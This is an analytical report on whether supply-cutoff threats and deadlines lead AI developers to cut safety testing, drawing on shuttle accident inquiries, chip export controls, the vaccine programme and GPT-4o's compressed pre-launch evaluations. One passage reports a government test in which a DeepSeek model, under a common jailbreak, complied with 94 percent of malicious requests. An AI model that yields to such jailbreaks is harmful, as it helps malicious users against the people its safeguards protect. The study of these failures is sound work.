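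In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of their sample. The archive's software checks every structure against its experimental data, which gives researchers a measure of quality that doesn't rely on opinion and that few other fields can match.

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist chooses how many months m to work on a project so as to maximise

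e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [π·θ₁ + (1−π)·θ₂]

Here r is the discount rate, P is the project's potential importance and Q(m) is its quality. The scientist finishes first with probability π and gets a share θ₁ of the credit, or finishes second and gets a smaller share θ₂. Working longer raises Q but lowers π.

P multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't directly affect the best choice of m. A scientist with no rivals would take the same care over an important protein as over an obscure one. But important proteins attract more rivals, so if the model is right, the most valuable projects should get the hastiest work.

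The data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein scored each protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts known before the work began. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

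Important proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without a race, but adjusting for measures of complexity barely changed the estimates. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which governments fund to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups have less interest in publishing first, and only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. The link between importance and low quality was weaker for these groups, whereas it should have been just as strong if difficulty were the whole explanation. The groups may differ from university laboratories in other ways, but the comparison suggests that racing causes at least part of the decline.

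Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how much competition a project appeared to face. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive expected to work faster and carry out fewer quality-control checks. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether pressure leads people to omit tests, and random assignment makes it more convincing than a comparison of existing projects. But it measures what researchers said they would do, and the pressure came from a rival, not from the loss of a laboratory.

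The scientists were rushing to avoid a fairly modest loss. An earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although they received less attention than the winners. If a partial loss is enough to make careful people rush, a cutoff that would damage a project without ending it might do so too. In the race models, the loser usually gets nothing, so these models may exaggerate how much has to be at stake before people rush.

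Other teams later solved the same proteins again, which restored most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Repairs to a protein structure can wait, but a flawed AI model may harm people after its release and before its developer can repair it.

### Cutoffs with and without a date

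The kind of pressure a threatened cutoff creates depends on its terms.

| Threat to a developer | Closest pressure in the studies | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new chips from a known date | Expiring budget | Rush of orders, with little direct effect on tests |
| Loss of all rented machines on a known date | Expiring budget | Rush to use the machines, with staff time running short |
| Loss of supply unless the developer releases a model by a set date | FDA review clock | Releases just before the date, and more faults found later |
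| Cutoff that could come at any time | Rival who may finish first | Less testing on every project, with no surge before a date |

The last row follows from the mathematics. A scientist who could be scooped on any day and a developer that could lose its supply on any day both face something very like a hazard rate, so both gain by finishing somewhat earlier, whatever the date. The structural biology results are therefore the best available guide to an undated threat, even though the danger in structural biology comes from a competitor.

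Haste caused by an undated threat is harder to detect. The studies of the FDA and of federal budgets compare decisions made near a date with decisions made further from it. With an undated threat, every decision is under pressure, so a researcher would need to compare the threatened developers with similar ones whose supply was secure, much as Hill and Stein used the structural genomics groups for comparison. Such developers would be hard to find because there are few leading AI developers, and chip restrictions tend to affect all of those in one country together.

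Small samples also make it hard to study the effects of threats that set a date. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs and still could not tell whether approval near a deadline multiplied the odds of withdrawal by 1.5 or by 30. Even if every AI developer published its testing dates and later failures, collecting a sample that large would take many years of major releases.

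## Accident inquiries that examined schedule pressure

Statistics can show that work done close to a deadline turns out worse, but rarely what people did differently. Accident investigators can question witnesses under oath and read their memos, so they can sometimes trace how a deadline led people to skip a particular check. Two inquiries into lost US space shuttles did this in detail.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

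The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA had set a schedule it lacked the resources to keep. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, which already strained its staff and equipment, and planned 15 for 1986. Flights followed each other so closely that NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review on January 15, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. After that shuttle landed, inspectors found O-ring erosion in one of its booster joints, but they finished four days after the review, so the reviewers did not have the result.

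NASA also had a formal launch constraint that should have stopped the flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed it in July 1985 after an earlier flight came back with a damaged backup seal. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior officials who approved launches did not know it existed.

On January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that it would be about 26°F at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had blown past the seals on that flight than on any other. In a teleconference that evening, the company recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Witnesses later described the rest of the evening to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. A senior NASA engineer said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch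 against the company's advice. Mulloy objected that the rule might prevent NASA from launching until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and their discussion lasted about 30. One of them asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. the company recommended launching.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't, because they had little data on how the seals behaved in such cold, and every earlier shuttle with damaged seals had come back safely.

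Reversing the burden of proof can change a decision even if nobody's estimate of the risk changes. If engineers must show that a launch is unsafe, rather than that it is safe, missing data will no longer stop it. An AI developer close to a supply cutoff could make the same switch by deciding to release its model unless somebody finds a serious fault. Any test that the staff had no time to run would then count in favour of release.

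The evidence that the burden of proof shifted is stronger than the evidence about why it shifted. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer", but one of them testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against the launch, inferred from the tone of the meeting that management was under great pressure. The commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch.

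The same inquiry examined a less famous case that more closely resembles a threatened cutoff. NASA planned to send two spacecraft towards Jupiter in May 1986 using Centaur, a rocket stage with highly volatile fuel that would ride in the shuttle's cargo bay. If NASA missed the launch window, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. It granted Centaur several safety waivers and was considering more. It also planned safety improvements for a later military version but, in the rush, did not approve them for the two Jupiter missions. After the Challenger accident halted the launches, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add the improvements. This reversal is what we would expect if the deadline had led NASA to leave them out, although the accident had also made NASA more cautious.

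### Columbia and the countdown to Node 2

Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the pressure on the shuttle programme to a deadline of February 19, 2004, when NASA was due to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing White House and congressional support for expanding it if it missed the date. This was a kind of conditional threat, but because the condition was launching on time, it rewarded speed instead of safety work.

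By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA chose it in 2001. Delays then used up the spare time, but NASA kept the date, which left it with ten flights to prepare and launch in less than 16 months. Managers briefed the head of the agency every month, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the days of margin left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. Senior managers told the board there was no undue pressure. Staff in both the shuttle and station programmes said there was, and the board agreed with them.

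NASA saved some of the time by cutting safety work. The station programme cut back testing at the launch site, and the shuttle programme reduced its structural inspections. Seven flight controllers worked on Columbia's last mission without up-to-date certification. By December 2002, managers expected Node 2 to be one or two months late anyway, but they kept the target date. In the race models, developers have no reason to take risks for a prize they can't reach, but NASA's staff kept taking risks, partly because, as the board put it, nobody wanted to be the one to say the date was impossible.

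The foam decision shows how a check can move past the event it was meant to protect:

1. In October 2002 the shuttle Atlantis lost a large piece of foam from the same part of the fuel tank that later shed foam onto Columbia.
2. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly". Under NASA's rules, somebody would then have had to fix the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch.
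3. Managers instead classified it as an "action", which carried no such requirement. They had never done this for a known foam loss from that part of the tank.
4. They set a deadline of December 5 for explaining the loss, although the next shuttle was due to launch on November 10.
5. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's mission, and the documents for Columbia's readiness review did not discuss the foam.

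A long delay to the November flight would have made NASA miss the Node 2 date and kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions, including the one about the foam. It also found that managers had grown used to foam losses over two decades. There is more direct evidence of schedule pressure from Columbia's flight itself, when Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, asked about the foam strike mainly to find out whether it would affect the next launch.

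### Vaughan's objection

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident believing it was a typical case of misconduct. The commission's report seemed to describe calculating managers who knew about the flaws and flew anyway, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. After years of work on NASA's records, Vaughan concluded in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the launch was a mistake and that the managers had followed NASA's rules.

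Vaughan calls the process behind it the normalization of deviance. Each time a booster came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, found a local cause and judged the risk acceptable. Most flights had no damage, so each new case looked isolated. Over several years they gradually came to accept more damage, and no single decision looked reckless to them.

Schedule pressure still matters in this account, but it works at what Vaughan calls a "prerational level", shaping what people consider normal before they weigh anything. It also affected the engineers who opposed the launch. They set their own deadline so that NASA could decide before the costly launch preparations began at midnight, and they sent their charts without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts, which weakened the case for delay. After the accident, two investigators compared temperature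 and damage across all earlier launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the data to make this comparison the night before the launch, but nobody thought of it.

Vaughan spells out what the difference means for penalties. The other contrasts in the table follow from the two accounts.

| | Deliberate corner-cutting | Gradual acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| When accepted risk rises | As a date gets close | Over years, as flawed flights end safely |
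| What staff believe | They are taking an extra risk | The risk is normal |
| Effect of penalties | They deter, if large enough | Small, because nobody sees a violation |
| After the pressure ends | Dropped checks return | The lower standard remains |

Columbia's history offers some support for both. In 1992, long before anyone had set a date for Node 2, NASA first launched a shuttle with an earlier foam loss still unexplained. But managers dropped the usual classification only in October 2002, when the schedule had no slack left. Ham had attended the review that cleared the November flight and, like the other managers there, had not challenged its reasoning. During Columbia's mission she wrote that the reasoning "was lousy then and still is", but her email does not show whether she had thought so at the review. Centaur fits deliberate corner-cutting better, because it had never flown on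 a shuttle, so no run of safe flights could have made its risks seem normal.

For AI developers, the two accounts differ most on how long an effect would last. A sudden threat could lead a developer to cut safety tests at once, and the developer should restore them when the threat is lifted. If a threat lasted for years, staff might release several half-tested models without trouble and come to think the shorter tests were sufficient, and lifting the threat would not change their minds. A conditional threat would also do little to deter staff who thought they were already meeting the condition, unless the supplier had set a fixed standard and sent someone to check.

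### Why inquiries cannot give a rate

Governments set up inquiries like these after disasters. If Challenger and Columbia had landed safely, nobody would have questioned their managers under oath about the schedule. Before Challenger, NASA launched six flights in a row under waivers of the O-ring constraint, and none led to a commission. Foam came off the same part of the shuttle's fuel tank on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, and only one of those seven, Columbia's last, ended in disaster.

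Accident inquiries can show how schedule pressure leads to a skipped check, but not how often it does so or how often a skipped check causes harm. NASA flew 113 shuttle missions up to and including Columbia's last, and lost two. If all 113 had been under schedule pressure, investigators would have found pressure before both accidents even if it had done no harm. Only a comparison with less hurried work can show whether pressure made accidents more likely, and the studies of drug approvals near deadlines tried to make such a comparison.

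Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators know which warning mattered and can pick it out from the many that came to nothing. Vaughan notes that danger signs that looked obvious after the accident had seemed weak, mixed or routine to the engineers at the time. Centaur is a partial exception to the selection problem because it never flew, although the commission would not have looked into it without the Challenger accident.

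### A fast programme that kept its trials

The US Covid-19 vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, shows that a project can hurry without dropping its main tests. It is a selected case too, since people remember it because it succeeded. Vaccine developers normally finish one stage of trials before starting the next, and wait for good results before paying for large-scale production. From May 2020, the programme overlapped these steps, and the government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money spent on its doses, but developers would not have skipped a trial.

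The final trials of the first two Covid-19 vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, each enrolled at least 30,000 people. In October 2020 the FDA asked for safety data covering at least two months after the last dose for at least half of the participants. This ruled out authorisation before the presidential election on November 3, although President Trump had talked of having a vaccine by then. The agency authorised both vaccines in December.

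The programme shortened the observation period. The FDA normally expects about six months of safety data before full approval. Trials of this size also couldn't reliably detect very rare harms. Because US officials were still monitoring the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after its release, they were able to pause it in April 2021 after finding six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million recipients.

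Several conditions made this speed possible. The government could afford to waste money. The virus was spreading quickly, so enough trial participants fell ill within months to show whether the vaccines worked. An outside regulator decided when there was enough evidence. The government also used emergency powers to give vaccine makers priority for scarce materials.

An AI developer facing a cutoff would probably have only the first of these, and only if it had rich investors. It usually decides for itself when a model is ready, so no outside body would make it stick to its tests as the deadline approached. It would also be at risk of losing supplies, whereas the vaccine makers got priority access to whatever they were short of.

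How much this matters depends on what the developer tries to do in parallel. Take the earlier developer that rents its chips, expects to lose them at month 6 and needs four months for training and three for testing. Suppose it has 1,000 chips, and training needs all of them while testing needs 200. It could start testing checkpoints at month 2. If it could rent 200 extra chips, it would finish on time provided that at least half of this early testing still counted for the final model. Without extra chips, the tests would slow down the training, and at least 60 percent would have to count. (These numbers are invented.)

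The developer in this example therefore has enough compute to overlap tests with training, as long as the model doesn't change too much late in training. Backing several candidates in case some failed, as the vaccine programme did, would take far more compute. Two training runs would use 8,000 chip-months, and the developer has only 6,000 before the cutoff. If its one model failed a serious test in month 5, the developer would have no other model to release and little time to fix the fault.

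Some preparation needs hardly any chips. While the model is training, the developer can write test plans, hire red-teamers and arrange access for outside reviewers, so that testing and review can start the day training ends.

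## What firms and states did when they expected to lose supply

Huawei and the Chinese AI developers saw a loss of supply coming, in most cases months ahead. Their cases therefore show more directly what a firm does with the time it has left than NASA's does, since NASA's managers faced a deadline but no threat to their supply of rockets. The evidence comes mostly from press reports based on unnamed insiders, who talked far more about chips than about tests.

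### Huawei's four months

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designed its best chips itself but relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce them. On May 15, 2020, the US Commerce Department announced that factories using American technology would need a licence to make those chips. Chips already in production that day could still ship until September 14, according to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020). *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reported that TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the announcement.

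Huawei had started preparing earlier, because the United States had put it on a trade blacklist in May 2019. TSMC began making more of Huawei's base-station chips late that year. According to TechCentral (2020), TSMC eventually shipped more than two million of them, which let Huawei keep supplying Chinese mobile networks through at least 2021. Huawei had more trouble getting enough phone chips. Leaked figures in PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* suggest that Huawei ordered as many as 15 million of its newest phone chips and received about 8.8 million.

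Huawei launched the Mate 40, the phone built around that chip, on October 22, more than five weeks after the last shipment and at about the usual time of year for the series. Huawei could store the chips, so it had no reason to rush the phone out before September 14. The threat made Huawei order chips sooner but hardly changed its product schedule, as we would expect from a ban on new deliveries.

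The notice period protected Huawei less than it seemed to. On August 17, with four weeks left, the Commerce Department said it would widen the rule and blacklist another 38 Huawei affiliates (Best, Dayanim and colleagues, 2020, *Commerce Simplifies—but Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei*). The wider rule blocked Huawei's obvious fallback of buying ready-made chips from other companies.

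Huawei then sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, and its total revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. Its consumer business shrank by about half, partly because of the Honor sale, while sales to network operators fell by only about 7 percent. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that its engineers had replaced 13,000 parts and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards since the restrictions began. That August, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The New York Times, places the company at the centre of China's AI effort.

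No known account of the notice period describes Huawei cutting product tests to beat the September deadline, though journalists may not have asked about it.

### Orders placed ahead of the chip controls

After the first US controls on AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia, the leading seller of such chips, made slower versions for China that met the limits. A year later the United States restricted those too. Fortune (2023) reported that the change put more than $5 billion of planned deliveries at risk. The new limits were due to take effect after 30 days, but six days after announcing them the government told Nvidia that they applied at once, so firms could not use the rest of the month for a last wave of shipments.

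Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, set off a much larger rush. One Chinese technology executive told KrASIA that the whole industry had expected a ban and that every major company had stockpiled. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports at least $16 billion of orders in the first three months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* puts orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent at about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, worth more than $12 billion if they all arrived.

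The three companies had asked Nvidia to deliver everything by the end of May, but the United States stopped sales in April. TechNode (2025) notes that several billion dollars' worth had already shipped but that it was unclear whether the rest was delivered. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge because of the ban, which suggests that much of what it had prepared for China never shipped. In July the US government said it would allow sales again. A company that had actually secured a year's supply would have outlasted the ban without changing any model's schedule.

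Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but they had warning that this might end. The US House of Representatives passed a bill against it in January 2026. By late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported that officials were preparing a rule to curb it. Early in November, Nvidia reportedly told overseas cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

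The reported rush for chip capacity came only after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive made new curbs look more likely. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), published on November 12, reported that some Chinese companies had contacted data centres about reserving capacity, smaller laboratories had considered doing so, and traders had begun hoarding restricted chips. BIS announced its rule three days later. The timing fits the earlier calculation, in which a modest rise in the estimated chance of a cutoff could change a developer's whole plan, though some companies may have quietly reserved capacity earlier.

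| Control | Formal notice | Early action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own chips, 2020 | About four months | TSMC raised output and filled existing orders | Large reserve of network chips, too few phone chips |
| Nvidia's slower chips, 2023 | 30 days, withdrawn after six | More than $5 billion of deliveries on order | Many deliveries at risk |
| H20, 2025 | None, but the industry expected it | At least $16 billion of orders in three months | Up to a year's supply |
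| Rented chips abroad, 2026 | 90 days for existing data centres | Attempts to reserve capacity | Little protection from early leases |

Renting early helped less than buying early because a customer cannot store rented computing time. Tencent's Martin Lau said the rule set everyone in China back "no matter when you actually started leasing", the Associated Press reported. The loss could be large, since the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, had estimated in October that chips rented abroad could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

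In the 2020, 2025 and 2026 cases, the firms believed the threats, needed the inputs and acted accordingly, which supports the first part of the path from threat to harm. Their planning horizons may not have stayed short, because a successful stockpile lengthens them again.

### Smuggled chips, cheaper training and late models

A developer that can smuggle chips has less to fear from a ban. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), newer data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about a million chips if each used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. Both figures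 are rough estimates, and they don't directly conflict because they cover different periods.

A single diversion operation may be large. AsiaOne reported that US prosecutors allege one company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and diverted a substantial part of them to China. The defendants have not been convicted.

Other developers learned to manage with fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips of a slower type covered by the 2023 rule. It reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months on that cluster. V3 uses only a small part of the model for any given word, and DeepSeek's engineers rewrote low-level code to work around the chips' slow connections. In summer 2024, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the chip bans, not money.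 DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to save compute, so the threat of further controls can't fully explain these efforts.

More recent reports describe delayed models. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. After the 2026 rule, Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, relayed insiders' accounts that Z.ai had wanted to release GLM-5.5 in November but was now aiming for the end of the year and might slip into 2027. The insiders also said that Moonshot's gap between top models could grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its computing abroad, which would push Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027.

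This does not look like a rush to beat the February deadline. Alibaba did launch its Qwen4-Max model in the week the rule took effect, but the data centres it might have been renting from still had 90 days to get a licence, so it had little to gain from releasing that week.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have contributed to the delays by blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Moonshot then reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Because Moonshot lost both rented chips and training material in the same month, outsiders can't tell much about the effect of either loss.

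A model released late may also have been tested only briefly. If training overruns and managers refuse to move the launch date any further, they can make up the time only by shortening the testing at the end, much as NASA's delays reduced its schedule margin before the Node 2 launch. The reports on GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 give expected release dates but not how long either laboratory plans to test.

### Safety work at the Chinese developers

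No known source links a threatened or actual supply cutoff to a Chinese developer skipping an evaluation. Outside assessments show weak safeguards and little disclosure at several of these companies, but that could have many causes.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China in AI, and it tested a downloaded copy without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app, but these two factors are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

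The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on their testing, disclosure and governance. In July 2025 it gave an F to both DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. By December it had raised both to the D range and put Alibaba there too. Meta and xAI, two American companies with huge numbers of chips and no cutoff to fear, also got grades in the D range. Z.ai's grade rose in the year the United States blacklisted it, though the institute may partly have been rewarding it for disclosing more.

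Developers' disclosures are a poor guide to the testing they did. The technical report that DeepSeek published with its R1 model in January 2025 contained almost nothing about safety tests. The version that *Nature* published in September, after reviewers had asked for more detail, included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek may have run those tests before the release without reporting them, or it may have run them later for the reviewers.

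Chip scarcity is a weak explanation for missing basic tests, because they need so little compute. Suppose a developer gives a model 100,000 harmful requests and each answer is 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). DeepSeek has reported that a server with eight of its chips produces about 14,800 tokens a second. The whole test would then take under four hours on one server, or about 30 chip-hours, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. Retraining a model to fix what the tests find and testing what it can do as an agent over long tasks both take much more compute, and scarcity could well limit those.

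The 2026 rule allows some testing on rented chips because it applies only above a threshold. Morrison Foerster put this at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which Cornelißen equates to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit covers all of a data centre's customers from the restricted places together, so a developer might have to share it. But a few hundred chips could run several copies of a finished model for testers, while a leading laboratory would struggle to train its next model on so few.

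Domestic regulation gives Chinese developers different priorities. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before a company offers many kinds of generative AI to the public. The technical standard behind it, issued in 2024, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of which concern political content, discrimination and privacy. A company might pass this assessment after extensive testing without ever checking whether its model could help somebody build a weapon. The Future of Life Institute has acknowledged that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary safety policies because they already answer to a regulator.

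Several of these developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The developer can't widen access in stages or withdraw the model if problems appear. That makes testing before release more valuable, but it also weakens the case for spending months on safeguards that users can remove. Meta released its models this way for years without a shortage of chips.

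Rivalry between companies can also shorten deadlines. DeepSeek and Moonshot both released reasoning models on January 20, 2025, and Alibaba followed with a new model on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year. Companies don't usually launch products on that holiday unless they are in a hurry. Competition is a more natural explanation for these dates than fear of a chip ban, though nobody outside the companies knows how much testing they skipped in the rush.

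All of these assessments came before the 2026 rule. A fair comparison would need to know when a developer finished training, finished testing and released each model, for models made before and after the threat. Chinese developers rarely publish the date they finished testing.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

Economists have better data on how landowners in the pine forests of North Carolina acted when they expected restrictions. The endangered red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Once a colony settled on private land, the US Endangered Species Act made it illegal for the owner to damage the habitat. Guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, cite estimates that one colony could cost an owner between $30,000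 and $200,000 in lost timber. An owner whose land had no woodpeckers could cut freely, and could keep the birds away by cutting the trees before they were old enough for nesting.

Lueck and Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. They used distance to existing woodpecker colonies as a measure of the threat, since the birds don't travel far to find new homes. Owners closer to the colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. Because the same law applied to all the owners, this is better evidence than a comparison between two states or two decades. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, separately found that owners near known or suspected habitat were more inclined to cut and to clear the whole stand.

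In an earlier analysis, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, Michael (1998) found the response among industrial landowners (timber companies) but not among other private owners. A large AI developer, with lawyers and planners who follow draft rules, is presumably more like the timber companies.

Early cutting seems to have faded. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of it in data from the 1990s. In the meantime the government had drafted rules that halved the required acreage, and from 1995 it offered Safe Harbor agreements, under which owners who protected the woodpeckers they already had would face no further restrictions. These policies may have contributed to the decline, but other things changed in those years as well. Ending early cutting also doesn't restore the trees already lost, since a 70-year-old pine takes 70 years to replace. Similarly,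 lifting a threat doesn't recall an open-weight model that a developer released in a hurry.

The woodpecker rules restricted landowners only if their land had something worth protecting, which gave them a reason to remove it. A chip supplier could make the same mistake by cutting off any developer whose tests revealed a dangerous ability, because the developer would be safest not running the tests. A supplier that wants to know about dangerous models would do better to require the tests and have someone other than the developer run them.

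### Forests, oil wells and data centres

A landowner who fears losing a forest can cut it down quickly because logging needs little investment, while an oil company must first pay for exploration and wells. Bohn and Deacon (2000), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, compared countries to see whether this difference affects how owners respond to the risk of losing their property. They estimated that risk from political conditions, such as the type of government and the amount of political violence, and from how those conditions correlated with investment across the economy. Where ownership was less secure, countries lost more forest but extracted their oil more slowly.

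Comparisons between countries are not conclusive. A government that can't protect property may also be bad at stopping illegal loggers, which would speed up deforestation whatever the legal owners expected. Weak policing is a less likely reason for slower oil extraction, so the difference between the two resources gives the investment explanation some support.

Most of the money for a planned data centre is still to be spent, as with an undeveloped oil field. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the 2026 rule. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. Some of this investment may move rather than disappear. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and use foreign data centres to run the finished ones, and Lau expects the laboratories to rely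 on Chinese chips in the long run.

A finished model, already paid for, is closer to a stand of mature trees, so a threat should make its developer hurry. A training run is somewhere between the two. A developer that owns its chips and is halfway through a run has an obvious reason to continue, while one that would have to sign a new cloud contract to start may decide to wait.

GLM-5.5 is an awkward case for this argument. Z.ai had meant to release it within weeks, so it seemed nearly ready, but it was still delayed. Perhaps Z.ai still needed rented chips to finish the model or serve it to customers. The delay to Kimi K4 fits the argument better because that model was much further from release.

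### Japan's oil in 1941

In 1941, Japan faced the same problem with far more at stake. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and by August it had in effect stopped selling oil to Japan, which bought about four-fifths of its supply from America. The head of Japan's naval staff, Admiral Nagano Osami, told the emperor that the stocks would last about two years, or 18 months if there was a war. On September 6, Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if diplomacy had failed by early October. They later extended the deadline to the end of November, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

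The cutoff had already happened by then, so the leaders' deadline depended on how much oil they had left. Every month of talks left them less to fight with. Chips differ because a developer that runs them for a month still has nearly all of them. A closer parallel would be a developer using up prepaid cloud hours that it can't renew.

Japan's leaders also had a study predicting that Japan would lose a war with the United States. A government institute had produced it in August by simulating the war, with young officials and officers acting as a mock cabinet.

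Historians disagree about how much the oil mattered. Scott Sagan has argued that the embargo left Japan's leaders with no acceptable alternative to a very risky war. Eri Hotta puts more weight on the leaders themselves, many of whom doubted that Japan could win but would not take responsibility for backing down. The leaders had already agreed on July 2, before the freeze, to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. A two-year supply of oil did not by itself require a decision in October. Naval planners were also worried about winter weather and the number of warships the United States was building, which would have pressed them towards an early date even if Japan had had plenty of oil.

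## How AI developers have treated safety testing when short of time

Western AI developers have run short of time because of launch dates and competition from rivals. None of the cases below resulted from a threat to a developer's supply of chips or power, so they are evidence only about the last step from threat to harm, in which a shortage of time leads a developer to skip or shorten safety work. Outsiders know more about testing at these companies than at Chinese ones, largely because staff talk to reporters. But staff mostly do so when something has gone wrong, and companies announce the pauses that make them look careful, so launches where testing went to plan rarely make the news.

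### From months to days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that the team testing for catastrophic risks had squeezed its work into one week to meet the date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before that testing began. The Wall Street Journal later gave the time as nine days and reported that staff worked 20-hour days and couldn't double-check their results. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said it had held back some features for further safety work.

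OpenAI's safety team tested GPT-4o before its launch in May but had no time to check the results. According to the Wall Street Journal, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's full safety report, published in August, rated this a medium risk by a small margin. Managers had therefore decided to launch without an accurate result, although having one might not have stopped them, because the company's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models.

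Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI behave as people intend), resigned that same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the criticism he made on leaving. That criticism covered several years, so it is weak evidence about the tests on GPT-4o.

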